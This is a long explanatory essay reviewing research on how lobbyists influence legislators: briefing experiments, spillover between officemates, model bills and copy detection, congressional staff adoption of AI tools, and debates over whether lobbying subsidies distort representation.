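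The briefings may have persuaded legislators by telling them something new, as informational theories predict. Or legislators may have already been inclined to support the bills but lacked the time to check them, in which case the briefings worked more like a subsidy. Zelizer found larger effects among legislators who often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Among legislators with average similarity to the sponsor by this measure, briefed ones cosponsored about twice as often as unbriefed ones (10.7 against 5.1 percent). At low similarity, the briefing made little difference. Both theories predict this pattern, and it was weaker and could have been due to chance when he measured similarity using only the session before the experiment.

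One bill provides better evidence of persuasion. It contained a drafting error serious enough to provoke powerful lobbyists, so Zelizer's briefing criticized it. Among legislators he had not briefed on this bill, 78 percent cosponsored it and 93 percent voted for it. Among the 20 or so he had briefed, both figures were more than 16 percentage points lower. The sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote, so the criticism seems to have reduced support even after it no longer applied. Help with a shared aim would not have reduced support. But Zelizer singled out this one bill afterwards, and the difference in cosponsorship could be due to chance.

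The setting probably made legislators easier to influence, since a briefing is more useful when nobody else is giving one. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier. After the committee was abolished, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 to 4.7 percent, with no similar fall for other bills. Veterans' bills are also popular with both parties, and Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous and divisive bill.

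### From one office to the next

An intermediary is useful to a lobbyist only if other legislators follow her. Most members of the southern legislature shared a suite with one or two colleagues, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Zelizer repeated his experiment in 2016 and, in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, combined the data from both years to find out what happened when a legislator's officemate had heard about a bill and the legislator hadn't.

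| Who received the briefing | Cosponsorship | Estimated effect after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.4 percent | |
| Only the officemate | 19.1 percent | 3.5 points |
| Only the legislator | 20.8 percent | 4.5 points |
| Both | 19.7 percent | 11.8 points |

The raw rates are misleading for two reasons. In 2016 the more popular bills happened to come up more often in the briefings, which inflates the rates in the second and third rows. The cases in the last row all come from 2015, because the design of the second experiment ruled out such cases. The adjusted estimates account for differences between bills and between legislators.

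From these estimates, Zelizer calculates that for every ten legislators a report won over, eight of their officemates followed. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he put the figure at six. Briefings took place between the fifth and eighth weeks of a 14-week session. Their direct effects began to appear around week eight or nine, but officemates did not follow until week ten or later. They also followed only on bills that reached the floor, where the estimated effect was 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 for bills that failed in committee. This suggests that legislators looked to their officemates when they had to take a position themselves.

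The evidence for this spread is weaker than it looks in the combined figures. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials* (2018) estimates the effect of an officemate's briefing at zero in 2015 and 6.4 points in 2016. A veterans' advocate also briefed some legislators in 2016. His briefings had almost no effect on those legislators (0.7 points), but the estimated effect on their officemates was 4.4 points. It is hard to see how a briefing could influence officemates more than the people who heard it, so some of the apparent spread in 2016 may be chance.

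Officemates had also mostly chosen one another. They tended to be friends from the same party who represented similar districts, whereas in the models of Schnakenberg and Awad, an ally has to influence less friendly colleagues. Another experiment in Zelizer's dissertation comes closer to that situation. A bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed bills it had selected at random. The discussions increased cosponsorship of and votes for those bills, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's.

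Christian Fong studied members of Congress who joined a committee mid-session. After the move, colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills voted with that member about four more times per session. They already agreed on 73 percent of votes, so this removed a fair part of their remaining disagreement. These studies make it plausible that legislators follow better-informed colleagues, as intermediary theories assume, but none of them examined a case in which a lobbyist started the process by informing an ally.

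### The same information from a lobbyist

The advocate in the 2016 experiment was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He and the caucus staffer, again Zelizer, gave the same information to different legislators. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) compares the two and adds three experiments from a northeastern state where the legislature meets all year and pays its members well.

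In the southern state, the researchers assigned 24 legislators to the advocate and 29 to the staffer, and randomly chose four of 16 bills for each legislator. Both men met nearly everyone on their lists. Legislators supported 16.3 percent of the bills when they had heard from neither man, 13.5 percent after the advocate's briefing and 26.7 percent after the staffer's. These figures suggest that only inside help increases support, and that it does so substantially.

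But two bills that were popular anyway had gone disproportionately to the staffer. After adjustment for this, his estimated effect was 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 10 points. The advocate's estimated effect was −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The gap between the two men could be due to chance. Camp and colleagues nevertheless state in their abstract, without this qualification, that the information was influential when it came from the staffer.

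The earlier experiment produced a similar estimate from more data, which makes it more likely that the staffer had a real effect. The advocate's result is low enough to make an effect of five points improbable. It is therefore reasonable to think that he was less persuasive than the staffer. Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff have more credibility than outside advocates, but with only one person in each role, the difference could equally come from how the two men presented the bills.

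The lobbyists in the northeastern experiments represented colleges that wanted money from the state budget. Legislators there don't cosponsor or vote on individual budget items, so the researchers counted tweets of support instead.

| Experiment | Lobbyist and method | Support without the briefing or report | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3 percent | 13.5 percent |
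| Student aid and building grants, 2016 | A college's own lobbyist, by email | 2.9 percent | 1.4 percent |
| The same two items, 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Student aid, 2018 | President of a trade association, by email | 0 percent | 0 percent |

None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. Sending the report twice didn't increase support either. Legislators who received the report on the same item in both 2016 and 2017 supported that item 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for those who never received the report.

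However, the second and third experiments tested something narrower than lobbying. The college lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but gave only some of them his one-page research report. The report added nothing noticeable to the effect of the request, which itself produced only about 20 endorsements over the two years. In 2018 the association's president made no request to the comparison group, but dozens of colleges were meeting legislators about student aid at the time, so many in that group had probably already heard the case.

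Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan (2020), in which a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. Together these results count against the theory that lobbyists win support by explaining a policy to any legislator who will listen. They fit better with cheap talk models, in which legislators discount advice from someone whose aims may differ from theirs.

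### What late tests can't settle

Camp and colleagues do not think their results refute Hall and Deardorff. When the lobbyists made contact, the bills already had more or less their final text, and in the three northeastern experiments they were heading for the floor. Most of the work that a lobbyist could have subsidised was therefore over. Expertise might matter earlier, when someone has to draft a bill, get it onto the agenda, win over an important chair or amend it in committee.

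Another problem is that the study measured support by tweets or signatures, which take hardly any work. One legislator replied to a lobbyist's email, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." Talking to a committee chair is the sort of effort a subsidy is supposed to encourage, but it would not have counted as support unless the legislator also tweeted.

The experiments also left out some of the most influential legislators. The college lobbyist had to reach a handful of party leaders, so the researchers could not assign them at random and dropped them from the study. The 2018 experiment excluded chamber leaders and holders of key committee posts. The remaining legislators included undecided members and opponents, and Hall and Deardorff expect help to have no effect on them. The failure to win them over is consistent with the subsidy theory, but it is not evidence that help makes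 allies work harder.

### A restaurant table and a friendly think tank

An experiment in California had a very different result. For *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided the state's legislators into three groups. The firm asked the first group for a meeting in their offices and the second for a meeting in a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and post about it on social media.

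*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own article in Good Authority, reports that support for the policy was over 25 percentage points higher among legislators in the restaurant group than in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points. The lower figure may count every office the firm invited, and the higher one only those that accepted. Either effect is large for a single meeting. The meals had the least effect on legislators whose views were far from the interest group's.

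Since the request was the same in both settings, information alone can't explain why the restaurant worked better. Grose and colleagues suggest that people are more relaxed and less distracted over a meal, and that giving up an evening or a lunch hour signals that the request matters. An exchange theorist would say that the guest was returning a favour. The subsidy theory explains little here, because a dinner does none of the office's work, though it does predict that sympathetic legislators will respond most. Lobbying in social settings is common. In a survey of lobbyists in ten states, 90 percent of the 316 who replied had done it.

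Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2022), in *More than Mere Access*, gave descriptions of an imaginary request to 436 congressional staffers, the aides who would normally handle one. The descriptions varied in who was asking, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Staffers were no more willing to meet donors or lobbyists than constituents. But they were more likely to use information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. These effects were especially large among strong partisans and people with more extreme views.

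The finding on access conflicts with Kalla and Broockman's field experiment, in which real offices gave donors better meetings. In a survey, staffers may not admit that they favour donors, or may not notice it. Their preference for friendly think tanks is more believable, since they have less reason to hide it.

This finding fits cheap talk models and the part of the subsidy theory in which allies trust one another enough to use each other's work. Staffers who saw information from an aligned think tank were also more likely to think it reflected what constituents wanted. If real staffers react the same way, policy analysis from allies may change what they believe about voters as well as save them time, although Hall and Deardorff treat these as separate kinds of influence.

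### Counting arguments instead of votes

The most direct test of effort comes from the air quality case, in which the Environmental Protection Agency proposed stricter limits on smog and soot in late 1996. In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler studied the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee, which was the agency's main overseer on this subject. They counted every substantive argument each member made for or against the proposal in letters to the agency and in five hearings. Individual members made as many as 40 arguments against it or 22 in favour, and some made none.

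Hall and Miler also interviewed 15 of the 22 main lobbyists and asked how often each had contacted every member's office. They sorted members into allies, undecideds and opponents using private files from the coalition of health and environmental groups. The coalition had rated each member's likely support more than a month before the lobbying began, so the lobbying couldn't have influenced the ratings.

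Both sides concentrated their lobbying on allies. Industry spent over $40 million on lobbying, according to press reports at the time, so it could presumably have afforded to approach everyone. Yet its lobbyists had over three times as many contacts with allies as with uncommitted members, and almost six times as many as with opponents. Neither side's lobbying seemed to respond to the other's, though it should have if groups were mainly defending their allies against rival persuasion.

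Allies who had more contact with lobbyists made more arguments. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical environmentalist on one of the relevant subcommittees would make about one argument without any contact from the health and environmental groups, and nearly four after 30 contacts. On the industry side, the number rose from 2.5 with no contact to about four after 30 contacts, and after 80 it was about ten higher than with no contact. Industry reached 30 contacts with nine members, whereas the health and environmental groups exceeded that number with only one.

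Industry's allies also held more powerful positions. Twenty contacts had about three times as much effect on the two subcommittee chairs, who both opposed the rule, as on an ordinary subcommittee member. Hall and Deardorff's productivity term predicts this difference.

The other theories fit this case poorly. Contacts with undecided members and opponents had no detectable effect on how much they argued for the lobbyist's side. More than half the committee's members had each received at least $30,000 from industry groups in the previous election cycle, and one had received $153,000. Once Hall and Miler took lobbying into account, this money didn't predict more effort from industry's allies or less from its opponents. That counts against both the theory that groups buy votes and Hall and Wayman's suggestion that they buy legislators' time.

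The weak point is the direction of cause, since lobbyists may have contacted allies who were going to speak up anyway. Hall and Miler checked for this with a statistical method that requires factors that affect how much a member is lobbied, and that affect how much the member argues only through that lobbying. They used party, the last election result, time on the committee and press mentions on clean air issues, and found no sign of bias. The check is not very convincing, because a long-serving member whom newspapers often mention on clean air would probably have plenty to say at a hearing without a lobbyist's help.

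The interviews give another reason for doubt. Lobbyists described "panic calls" from young aides just before hearings, when their bosses needed questions to ask. In those cases the hearing caused the contact. The aide still received a subsidy, but legislators would have made some of the arguments that Hall and Miler attribute to lobbying even without it, though perhaps more vaguely.

This was a single, unusually prominent fight, and it involved some persuasion. Lobbyists on both sides told Hall and Miler that they had tried to get weakly committed members to sign letters written by more active colleagues. More arguments didn't necessarily mean more influence. Industry had about twice as many contacts with committee members as the other side, but President Clinton still approved the new standards in June 1997.

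### Which bills move

Work by allies should affect a bill's chances well before the final vote. In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) tracked bills using records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin of which organisations supported or opposed each one. Lobbying didn't win votes on the committees that considered the bills, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. More generally, lobbying against a bill predicted its fate better than lobbying for it.

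This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that groups buy votes, at least in committee. It fits the subsidy theory better, because getting a bill onto the agenda takes work, some of which a lobbyist can do for an ally. The theory can also explain the advantage of opponents, since a friendly chair can stop a bill with little effort. But a group might also persuade the chair that the bill is a bad one, or exchange a favour for the chair's help, and agenda records would look the same in each case.

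Butler and Miller also did not assign lobbying at random. Groups may oppose bills that already have serious weaknesses, or save their support for bills that have a good chance of passing. The results locate influence at the stage where Camp and colleagues suspected it might be, but they don't show what the lobbyists contributed there. Researchers can look for more direct evidence of help with drafting, at least, by comparing the text of a bill with what a group supplied.

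## Bills drafted by outside groups

Researchers can sometimes trace a lobbyist's draft bill, unlike a vote count read out over the phone, because the draft's sentences may reappear in the bill that a legislator introduces. Most of this research concerns *model bills*, ready-made texts that an outside group offers to legislators, usually in many states at once.

The best-known supplier is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) describes how it works. About 2,000 state legislators, most of them Republicans, belonged at the time, each paying $50 a year. Companies paid $7,000 to $25,000. Legislators and companies sit together on task forces that approve model bills, many of which come from the companies' own lawyers. ALEC then distributes the texts at conferences and online,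 answers legislators' research questions and supplies witnesses for hearings.

A model bill is close to the matching grant in Hall and Deardorff's theory, since it achieves nothing until a legislator introduces it and works for it. ALEC makes no campaign contributions, which rules them out as a rival explanation for its success. But its corporate members often pay for legislators' trips to its conferences, and an exchange theorist would count those trips as favours.

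Lobbyists also take model bills directly to likely sponsors. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office emailed a think tank's model bill on campus speech to the legislature's nonpartisan lawyers and asked them to draft it "as stated".

### How researchers detect copying

Most text comparisons look for long runs of the same words in the same order. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* uses a method biologists developed to match genetic sequences. It adds 2 points for each matching word, subtracts 1 for each mismatch or gap, and finds the pair of passages with the highest total score.

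*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of two passages, one from an Alaska bill and one from a North Carolina bill, that together get 23 points under the detector's scoring rule.

| Alaska | North Carolina | Points |
|---|---|---|
| is amended by adding | is amended by adding | +8 |
| (gap) | a | −1 |
| new | new | +2 |
| sections | article | −1 |
| to read: article | to read: article | +6 |
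| 6. | 80. | −1 |
| compact for a balanced budget | compact for a balanced budget | +10 |

Only the last row concerns the policy. The other 13 points come from phrases that legislatures use in bills on any subject, and this boilerplate is a major cause of false matches. The detector's developers got a decent set of matches by keeping only those that scored above 100, which requires at least 50 matching words.

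Linder and colleagues instead reduce the score of any match whose vocabulary is common. They compare its words with those of 1,000 randomly chosen matches, rate each similarity from 0 to 1, and calculate

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity).

With an average similarity of 0.6, the 23 points would fall to 9.2.

A high cut-off avoids false matches but misses real ones. When Linder and colleagues tested their scores against lists of bills on the same policy, high scores were reliable, but most pairs of bills on the same list scored below the cut-off. Legislators will escape detection if they reword a borrowed idea or copy a model bill that the group never published.

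Even a genuine match may not show who wrote the text. The detector found that a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill matched a 2012 Louisiana bill almost word for word. The Wisconsin sponsors could have copied Louisiana's bill, or both states could have used the same group's draft.

### Who uses model bills

Hertel-Fernandez used a leaked scorecard on which ALEC had listed the state laws based on its models in 1995. The scorecard listed 231 laws, and the median state had three. He combined this list with a survey of state legislators from the same year.

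States enacted more ALEC bills when their legislators spent less time on legislation relative to campaigning and constituents' problems. The estimated number ranges from about 14 bills in the state where legislators spent the least relative time on legislation to two in the state where they spent the most. States that spent less on staff and other resources for each legislator also enacted more, as did conservative states.

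He then examined 1,236 legislators in ten states. Those who led no committee took about 17 percent of the bills they introduced or sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more posts as chair or vice-chair. Committee leaders usually have more staff and know their subjects better, so they have less need for bills written by others.

These results favour the subsidy theory over exchange theory. The political scientist Lynda Powell has argued that interest groups should have the most influence in well-resourced, full-time legislatures, where seats are worth more and campaigns cost more. Hertel-Fernandez found the opposite, although the group he studied gives no campaign money, which makes it a favourable case for his argument.

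California and New York, which have large professional legislatures, were among the five states where members introduced the most ALEC bills, but they enacted very few. Well-staffed legislatures may therefore be better at rejecting model bills, even if some of their members want them just as much. The comparison of individual legislators is better evidence than the comparison of states that inexperience and a lack of staff increase demand for them.

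Ideology also mattered. The predicted share of ALEC bills was 22 percentage points higher for the most conservative legislator than for the most liberal, as one would expect if the help goes to allies. Hertel-Fernandez also argues that a shortage of resources has a larger effect on conservatives. He estimates that for the most conservative legislator, having no committee posts instead of three raises the share from 10 to 35 percent. The evidence for this claim is weaker than these figures suggest, because in both of his analyses the term that tests it directly could easily be due to chance, and equations of this type tend to produce larger gaps among legislators who use ALEC bills heavily even when the claim is false.

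Legislators short of staff also copy from one another. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray compared the texts of 12 policies that spread across the states between 1982 and 2014. Less professional legislatures copied more from states that had acted earlier, most likely because they lacked money for staff. Model bills may therefore appeal to legislators partly because they save work, regardless of who wrote them.

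### How common are they?

The largest count comes from a 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills and used a computer to compare them with nearly a million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. Legislators had introduced at least 10,000 near copies of the model bills, and more than 2,100 of these copies became law. Over 4,000 of the 10,000 benefited industry.

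According to the Center for Public Integrity's description of the method, the 10,000 bills scored at least 80 out of 100 for shared text. Roughly another 10,000 scored lower but were probably partial copies. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin used a broader definition that counted shared concepts as well as wording. They attributed 10,370 bills introduced and 1,573 laws enacted between 1995 and 2013 to a single business group's model bills.

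The near copies made up about 1 percent of the bills in the 2019 investigation, but *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger 2022) found much more outside drafting in California. Official bill analyses there may name the outside person or organisation that wrote a bill and found a legislator to carry it. Between 1993 and 2014, 40 percent of bills introduced in the state had such a sponsor, as did over 60 percent of those that became law. Text comparison would miss a bill that a group wrote for California alone and never published as a model.

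Kroeger's findings also qualify the argument about capacity. California has one of the best-resourced state legislatures, yet outsiders wrote a large part of its legislation, so good staffing evidently doesn't end the demand for outside drafts. But individual members used fewer of these bills as they gained experience, which fits Hertel-Fernandez's results for committee leaders.

In California, bills from outside groups were more likely to pass than otherwise similar bills. Molly Jackman found in an analysis for Brookings that ALEC bills had a better chance of passing than most bills in 2011 and 2012. The groups may have kept helping the bills' sponsors after introduction, or they may have chosen proposals that were likely to pass anyway.

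### Would the sponsor have acted anyway?

If Representative Lind introduces the hospital association's draft word for word, the copied text doesn't show what she would have done without it. She might have written much the same bill, in which case the draft freed her staff for other work. She might have written a different bill, with her condition that hospitals keep an emergency room, or she might have introduced nothing.

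Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that his statistics can't settle this. To do so, he would need a change in staffing or in support for business that was unrelated to what legislators already wanted. Instead, he turned to what legislators had said about their reasons. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, called ALEC "a great resource" for a part-time legislator. Between sessions, his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week.

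Whisnant sounds like an ally who needed help, but some sponsors had little interest in the cause. Joe Haveman, a Michigan state senator, said in the 2019 investigation that a lobbyist had approached him with a bill to shield one company from asbestos claims. He agreed with the draft but said the bill "really had nothing to do with my passion for anything". He probably would not have written the bill himself. Under the subsidy theory, groups should concentrate on strong allies, but a group that needs only one sponsor in each state may settle for a weak ally.

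Other sponsors didn't know what they were supporting. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had put his name to 72 copied bills, though he was the main sponsor of only one. Legislators in the state seek cosponsors with short memos that leave out a bill's text and who wrote it. One of the 72 bills protected a company from asbestos claims, but Murt said he would never support limiting victims' ability to sue.

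In Virginia, Delegate Patrick Hope said that even fellow progressives sometimes introduced ALEC bills because they lacked the staff to find out how the bills would affect workers. Such cases don't fit the subsidy theory's assumption that lobbyists and the legislators they help share an aim.

### Why a shortage of staff makes a draft worth more

Hall and Deardorff's equations don't quite explain why a short-staffed legislator should gain more from a draft bill than a well-staffed one. If two equally productive offices give an issue the same share of their effort, a free hour adds the same amount of work on that issue in both offices, regardless of how many staff they have.

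Experience is one reason the gain might differ. A draft that saves a specialist on a committee's staff five hours could save a new aide forty, so the same document is a larger gift to the new aide's office. Another reason is that half a bill is useless. Suppose a bill takes 80 hours to research and write, or 10 hours to check if somebody else has written it. An office with 500 hours in a session saves 70 of them by using a model. An office with 50 hours couldn't have written the bill at all, but now it can introduce one and still have 40 hours left. (These numbers are an illustration.)

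Members of Congress have far more staff than Whisnant did, but on technical subjects they can be in a similar position. From 1972 they had the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional agency that explained science and technology to them. A board split equally between the parties oversaw it, and its reports usually set out policy options instead of recommending one. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, the same year the new House majority cut committee staff by about a third. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since taken on some of this work, and in 2019 it created a dedicated science and technology team to do more of it.

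The subsidy theory implies that congressional offices would have turned to lobbyists for more technical explanation after the Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995. The closure alone can't establish that they did, because Congress was cutting its other staff at the same time.

Support agencies still face tight budgets. The Washington Examiner's *Senate appropriators reject House cuts to congressional funding for Capitol Hill operations* (2025) reports that a Senate spending bill would give the Congressional Budget Office $71.4 million of the $77.7 million it had requested. The House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the GAO's funding in its bill for the same year.

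### AI tools as staff labour

Congress has begun to give its staff AI tools that can do some of the same work. The House banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 but reversed that decision in September 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). A hearing transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) shows that 150 members' offices had licences at the time of the hearing, and every office was due to be offered them in January. POPVOX, a civic technology company, puts the House-wide rollout at roughly 6,000 one-year licences. All House staff got access to a secure AI chatbot in June, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026).

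Each Senate employee could have a free licence for either ChatGPT Enterprise or Google's Gemini, and Copilot was also free, according to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* (2026).

Public spending records show some of the AI tools that House offices bought for themselves, but they don't list the House's spending on Copilot separately. POPVOX found about $71,000 of spending on named AI tools in the first three months of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. ChatGPT accounted for most of the purchases. The Next Web, citing a CNBC analysis, reports that at least 71 members' offices, about one in six, paid for ChatGPT in the year to March 2026.

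Staff use AI tools for work that lobbyists also offer to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes aides using AI to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. Representative Julie Fedorchak's office used ChatGPT to build a searchable database of legislation and produce briefing memos from it. She said this saved "dozens and dozens of hours" of staff time a week, according to Quartz (2026). That figure is the office's own estimate and doesn't measure the quality of the memos.

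OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also helped run training sessions for senior congressional staff. A company that lobbies Congress might hope for goodwill in return, but a general-purpose chatbot is not a legislative subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense, because it helps opponents as much as allies, and on every issue.

The studies of copied bills cover years before AI drafting tools existed, so the effect of faster drafting on lobbying can only be inferred. Suppose an aide needs 40 hours to write an amendment and 10 to check one from the hospital association. The association's draft saves 30 hours. If AI lets the aide write a reliable amendment in 15 hours, and checking the association's still takes 10, the draft saves only 5. Groups would then do better to offer what a chatbot can't, such as unpublished data or news of what a wavering member will accept.

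An office might spend the time that AI saves on issues other than the association's. If AI made the office equally more productive on every issue, then under the model it would divide its effort as before. A weak ally would get more done on hospitals but would still give them only a small share of its effort.

Lobbyists can use AI to draft bills, and may send legislative offices many more of them. Committees would have no more time for hearings, and aides would have more text to check, so aides might rely more on groups they already trust. AI drafting could help groups that can't afford lawyers, but it wouldn't give them conferences like ALEC's. Hertel-Fernandez told reporters for the 2019 investigation that legislators' lasting relationships with ALEC matter as well as its model bills.

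AI would probably also make copying harder to detect. The developers of the Legislative Influence Detector hoped that it would force lobbyists to rewrite a bill every time they wanted to hide its origin, but AI can now rewrite one in seconds. Two offices that give the same chatbot similar instructions might also end up with similar bills, even if no lobbyist had contacted either office.

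## Whether help from lobbyists distorts representation

In a 2023 Pew poll that Serlin and You cite, 73 percent of Americans said lobbyists and special interest groups had too much influence over members of Congress. The complaint is easy to understand if groups buy votes, but it is less obvious who is wronged if they mostly help legislators do what they already wanted to do. People who accept the subsidy theory disagree about this.

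### Representation without corruption

Hall and Deardorff first argue that lobbyists improve representation. No member of Congress has time to represent every constituent on every issue, and free analysis and labour from lobbyists let a member do more for the people in her district. Groups with no campaign money can also provide this help, which seems to weaken the complaint that lobbying favours private interests.

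Research and lobbyists cost money, so lobbyists' help goes mainly to causes with wealthy supporters. Hall and Deardorff argue that this violates the principle that citizens deserve equal representation. Public interest groups can influence legislators, but they may not have enough resources to offset business groups.

This can happen without anyone behaving badly. When the hospital association offers to help with an amendment Lind likes, she doesn't face the ethical test she would face if a lobbyist hinted at a campaign cheque and asked her to act against her own views. She feels grateful, and would be sincere in telling a reporter that lobbyists help her do her job. Meanwhile, her aide puts off some task far down the office's list. Neither of them knows which task it was, or whether they would ever have got to it, so the constituents who lose out don't know either.

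### Can the help reach people without lobbyists?

Help from a wealthy group might free up a legislator's time for constituents who have no lobbyist. Hall and Deardorff think this depends on whether lobbying works as a simple grant or as a matching grant, which grows with the legislator's own effort. Suppose the hospital association gives Lind's office ten hours of work. Hall and Deardorff's equations give the following results, where a higher σ means that Lind shifts effort between issues more readily.

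| Hours of work on each issue | No help | Simple grant | Matching grant, σ = 0.5 | Matching grant, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural hospitals | 40 | 44 | 47.2 | 54.9 |
| Crop insurance | 30 | 33 | 31.4 | 27.5 |
| AI test reporting | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| Everything else | 20 | 22 | 20.9 | 18.4 |

With a simple grant, the association in effect lends Lind an extra aide and lets her decide what he does. A matching grant reduces the hours spent on other issues only if σ is above 1.

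Even a simple grant leaves offices unequal. A colleague whose voters care mostly about something that no group funds still has 100 hours, while Lind now has 110. Hall and Deardorff count this as a breach of equality even if some neglected constituents gain a little. Someone who cares only about how much representation each person gets, not how it compares with others', could accept this inequality. But a committee has time for only a few bills, so extra work on one can push another off the agenda, leaving the second bill's supporters worse off in absolute terms too.

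The mixed evidence on spillovers doesn't show which kind of grant is more common. Serlin and You sometimes found that lobbying on some issues was associated with less effectiveness on others. This was because legislators introduced fewer bills on those other issues, not because a smaller share of their bills became law. The pattern suggests that lobbying diverts attention, though Serlin and You don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

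### Lessig's version

In *Republic, Lost*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2011) imagines a new member of Congress who campaigned on stopping internet piracy and helping working mothers on welfare. On her first day, lobbyists line up to help her with piracy, but nobody offers to help with the other issue. After two years, she can truthfully say that she worked only on causes she believed in, but how she divided her work between them depended more on the help available than on how important she thought each one was.

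Hall and Deardorff raise this worry themselves, and Lessig quotes them in support of it. He adds that lobbying can keep legislators from hearing one side at all. When he worked on copyright policy, he met legislators who had no idea that anyone could believe in copyright and still disagree with the film and music industries. In October 2009, financial institutions had 1,537 registered lobbyists working on the financial reform bill, 25 times as many as consumer groups, unions and other supporters of strong reform. If legislators form their views after hearing mostly from one side, lobbying has partly shaped the aims they share with lobbyists.

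Lessig also thinks legislators choose positions in advance to attract donors. A new member with no opinion on sugar tariffs can adopt the one donors prefer. A study of votes that changed after a contribution would miss this, because she never changes her vote. He points to first-term Democrats in competitive districts who voted to exempt car dealers from a consumer protection law, while senior Democrats on the same committee did not.

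Lessig considers this consistent with the subsidy theory. It fits the finding that groups lobby their allies, but the prospect of campaign money motivates the legislator, so it is a form of exchange theory in which the legislator expects payment later. His evidence is also weak. It consists largely of former members' recollections, and the first-term Democrats may have worried about car dealers as local employers rather than as donors.

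### The richer side wins about half the time

Lobbying resources are very unequal. Business pays for the great majority of federal lobbying, and unions accounted for only 1.26 percent of spending in 2009, by Lessig's figures.

Yet money is a poor predictor of who wins. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues picked organisations at random from disclosure reports, with the most active more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. The researchers followed the resulting 98 issues, including obscure ones that never came to a vote, for four years. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side", whether or not the members worked together.

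Trade associations in the study spent an average of $1.26 million on lobbying, corporations spent $1.05 million, and citizen groups spent $178,000. But the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on only 52 percent of the 64 issues where the researchers could make the comparison. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent of the time.

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60. Their results rule out 80 percent. But with only 64 issues, the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 points, so they could have missed a real advantage of 60 to 40.

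Support from allies in government predicted success slightly better. Sides with more support from officials such as committee chairs and department heads did somewhat better on three of the four measures, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.18. This fits the subsidy theory, in which groups need powerful allies to get anything done, but such officials may also prefer to join a side that is likely to win.

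### How unequal resources can matter anyway

One reason for the weak results is that rich and poor groups often share a side. Telephone companies wanted to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. They paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to give it a public face. Everyone in such a coalition wins or loses together, so a group's own wealth can't predict its success. (This coalition lost. The House passed the bill with only two votes against, but the Senate ran out of time, and the budget surplus that would have paid for it disappeared.)

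Wealthy groups also provoke wealthy opponents, so a side with plenty of resources can still lose. When President Clinton sought permanent normal trade relations with China, opponents had the House Democrats' vote-counting operation, while supporters had the White House, three former presidents and much of American business.

A third reason is that existing policy reflects earlier lobbying. On about six in ten issues, policy had not changed after four years. An industry that won a tax break decades ago only has to keep it, and the original victory would not appear in a study of recent changes.

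Finally, the sample contains only issues that some lobbyist was working on, so it omits causes with no lobbyist, which are the ones Hall and Deardorff expect to suffer. Kimball, Baumgartner and colleagues (2012), in *Who cares about the lobbying agenda?*, compared the 98 issues with the problems Americans told pollsters were the country's most important, and found no resemblance. The comparison is rough, because people may name problems such as crime that states mostly handle. Rich and poor Americans had similar priorities, so the lobbying agenda didn't reflect either group's.

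These explanations also help explain an apparent contradiction that the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) describes. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Their study looked at whether organised groups or ordinary citizens got their way, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues looked at which of the competing sides won. If two industries fight over a tax rule, one of them loses even if average citizens had no influence on the result.

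### Do groups pull legislators away from their voters?

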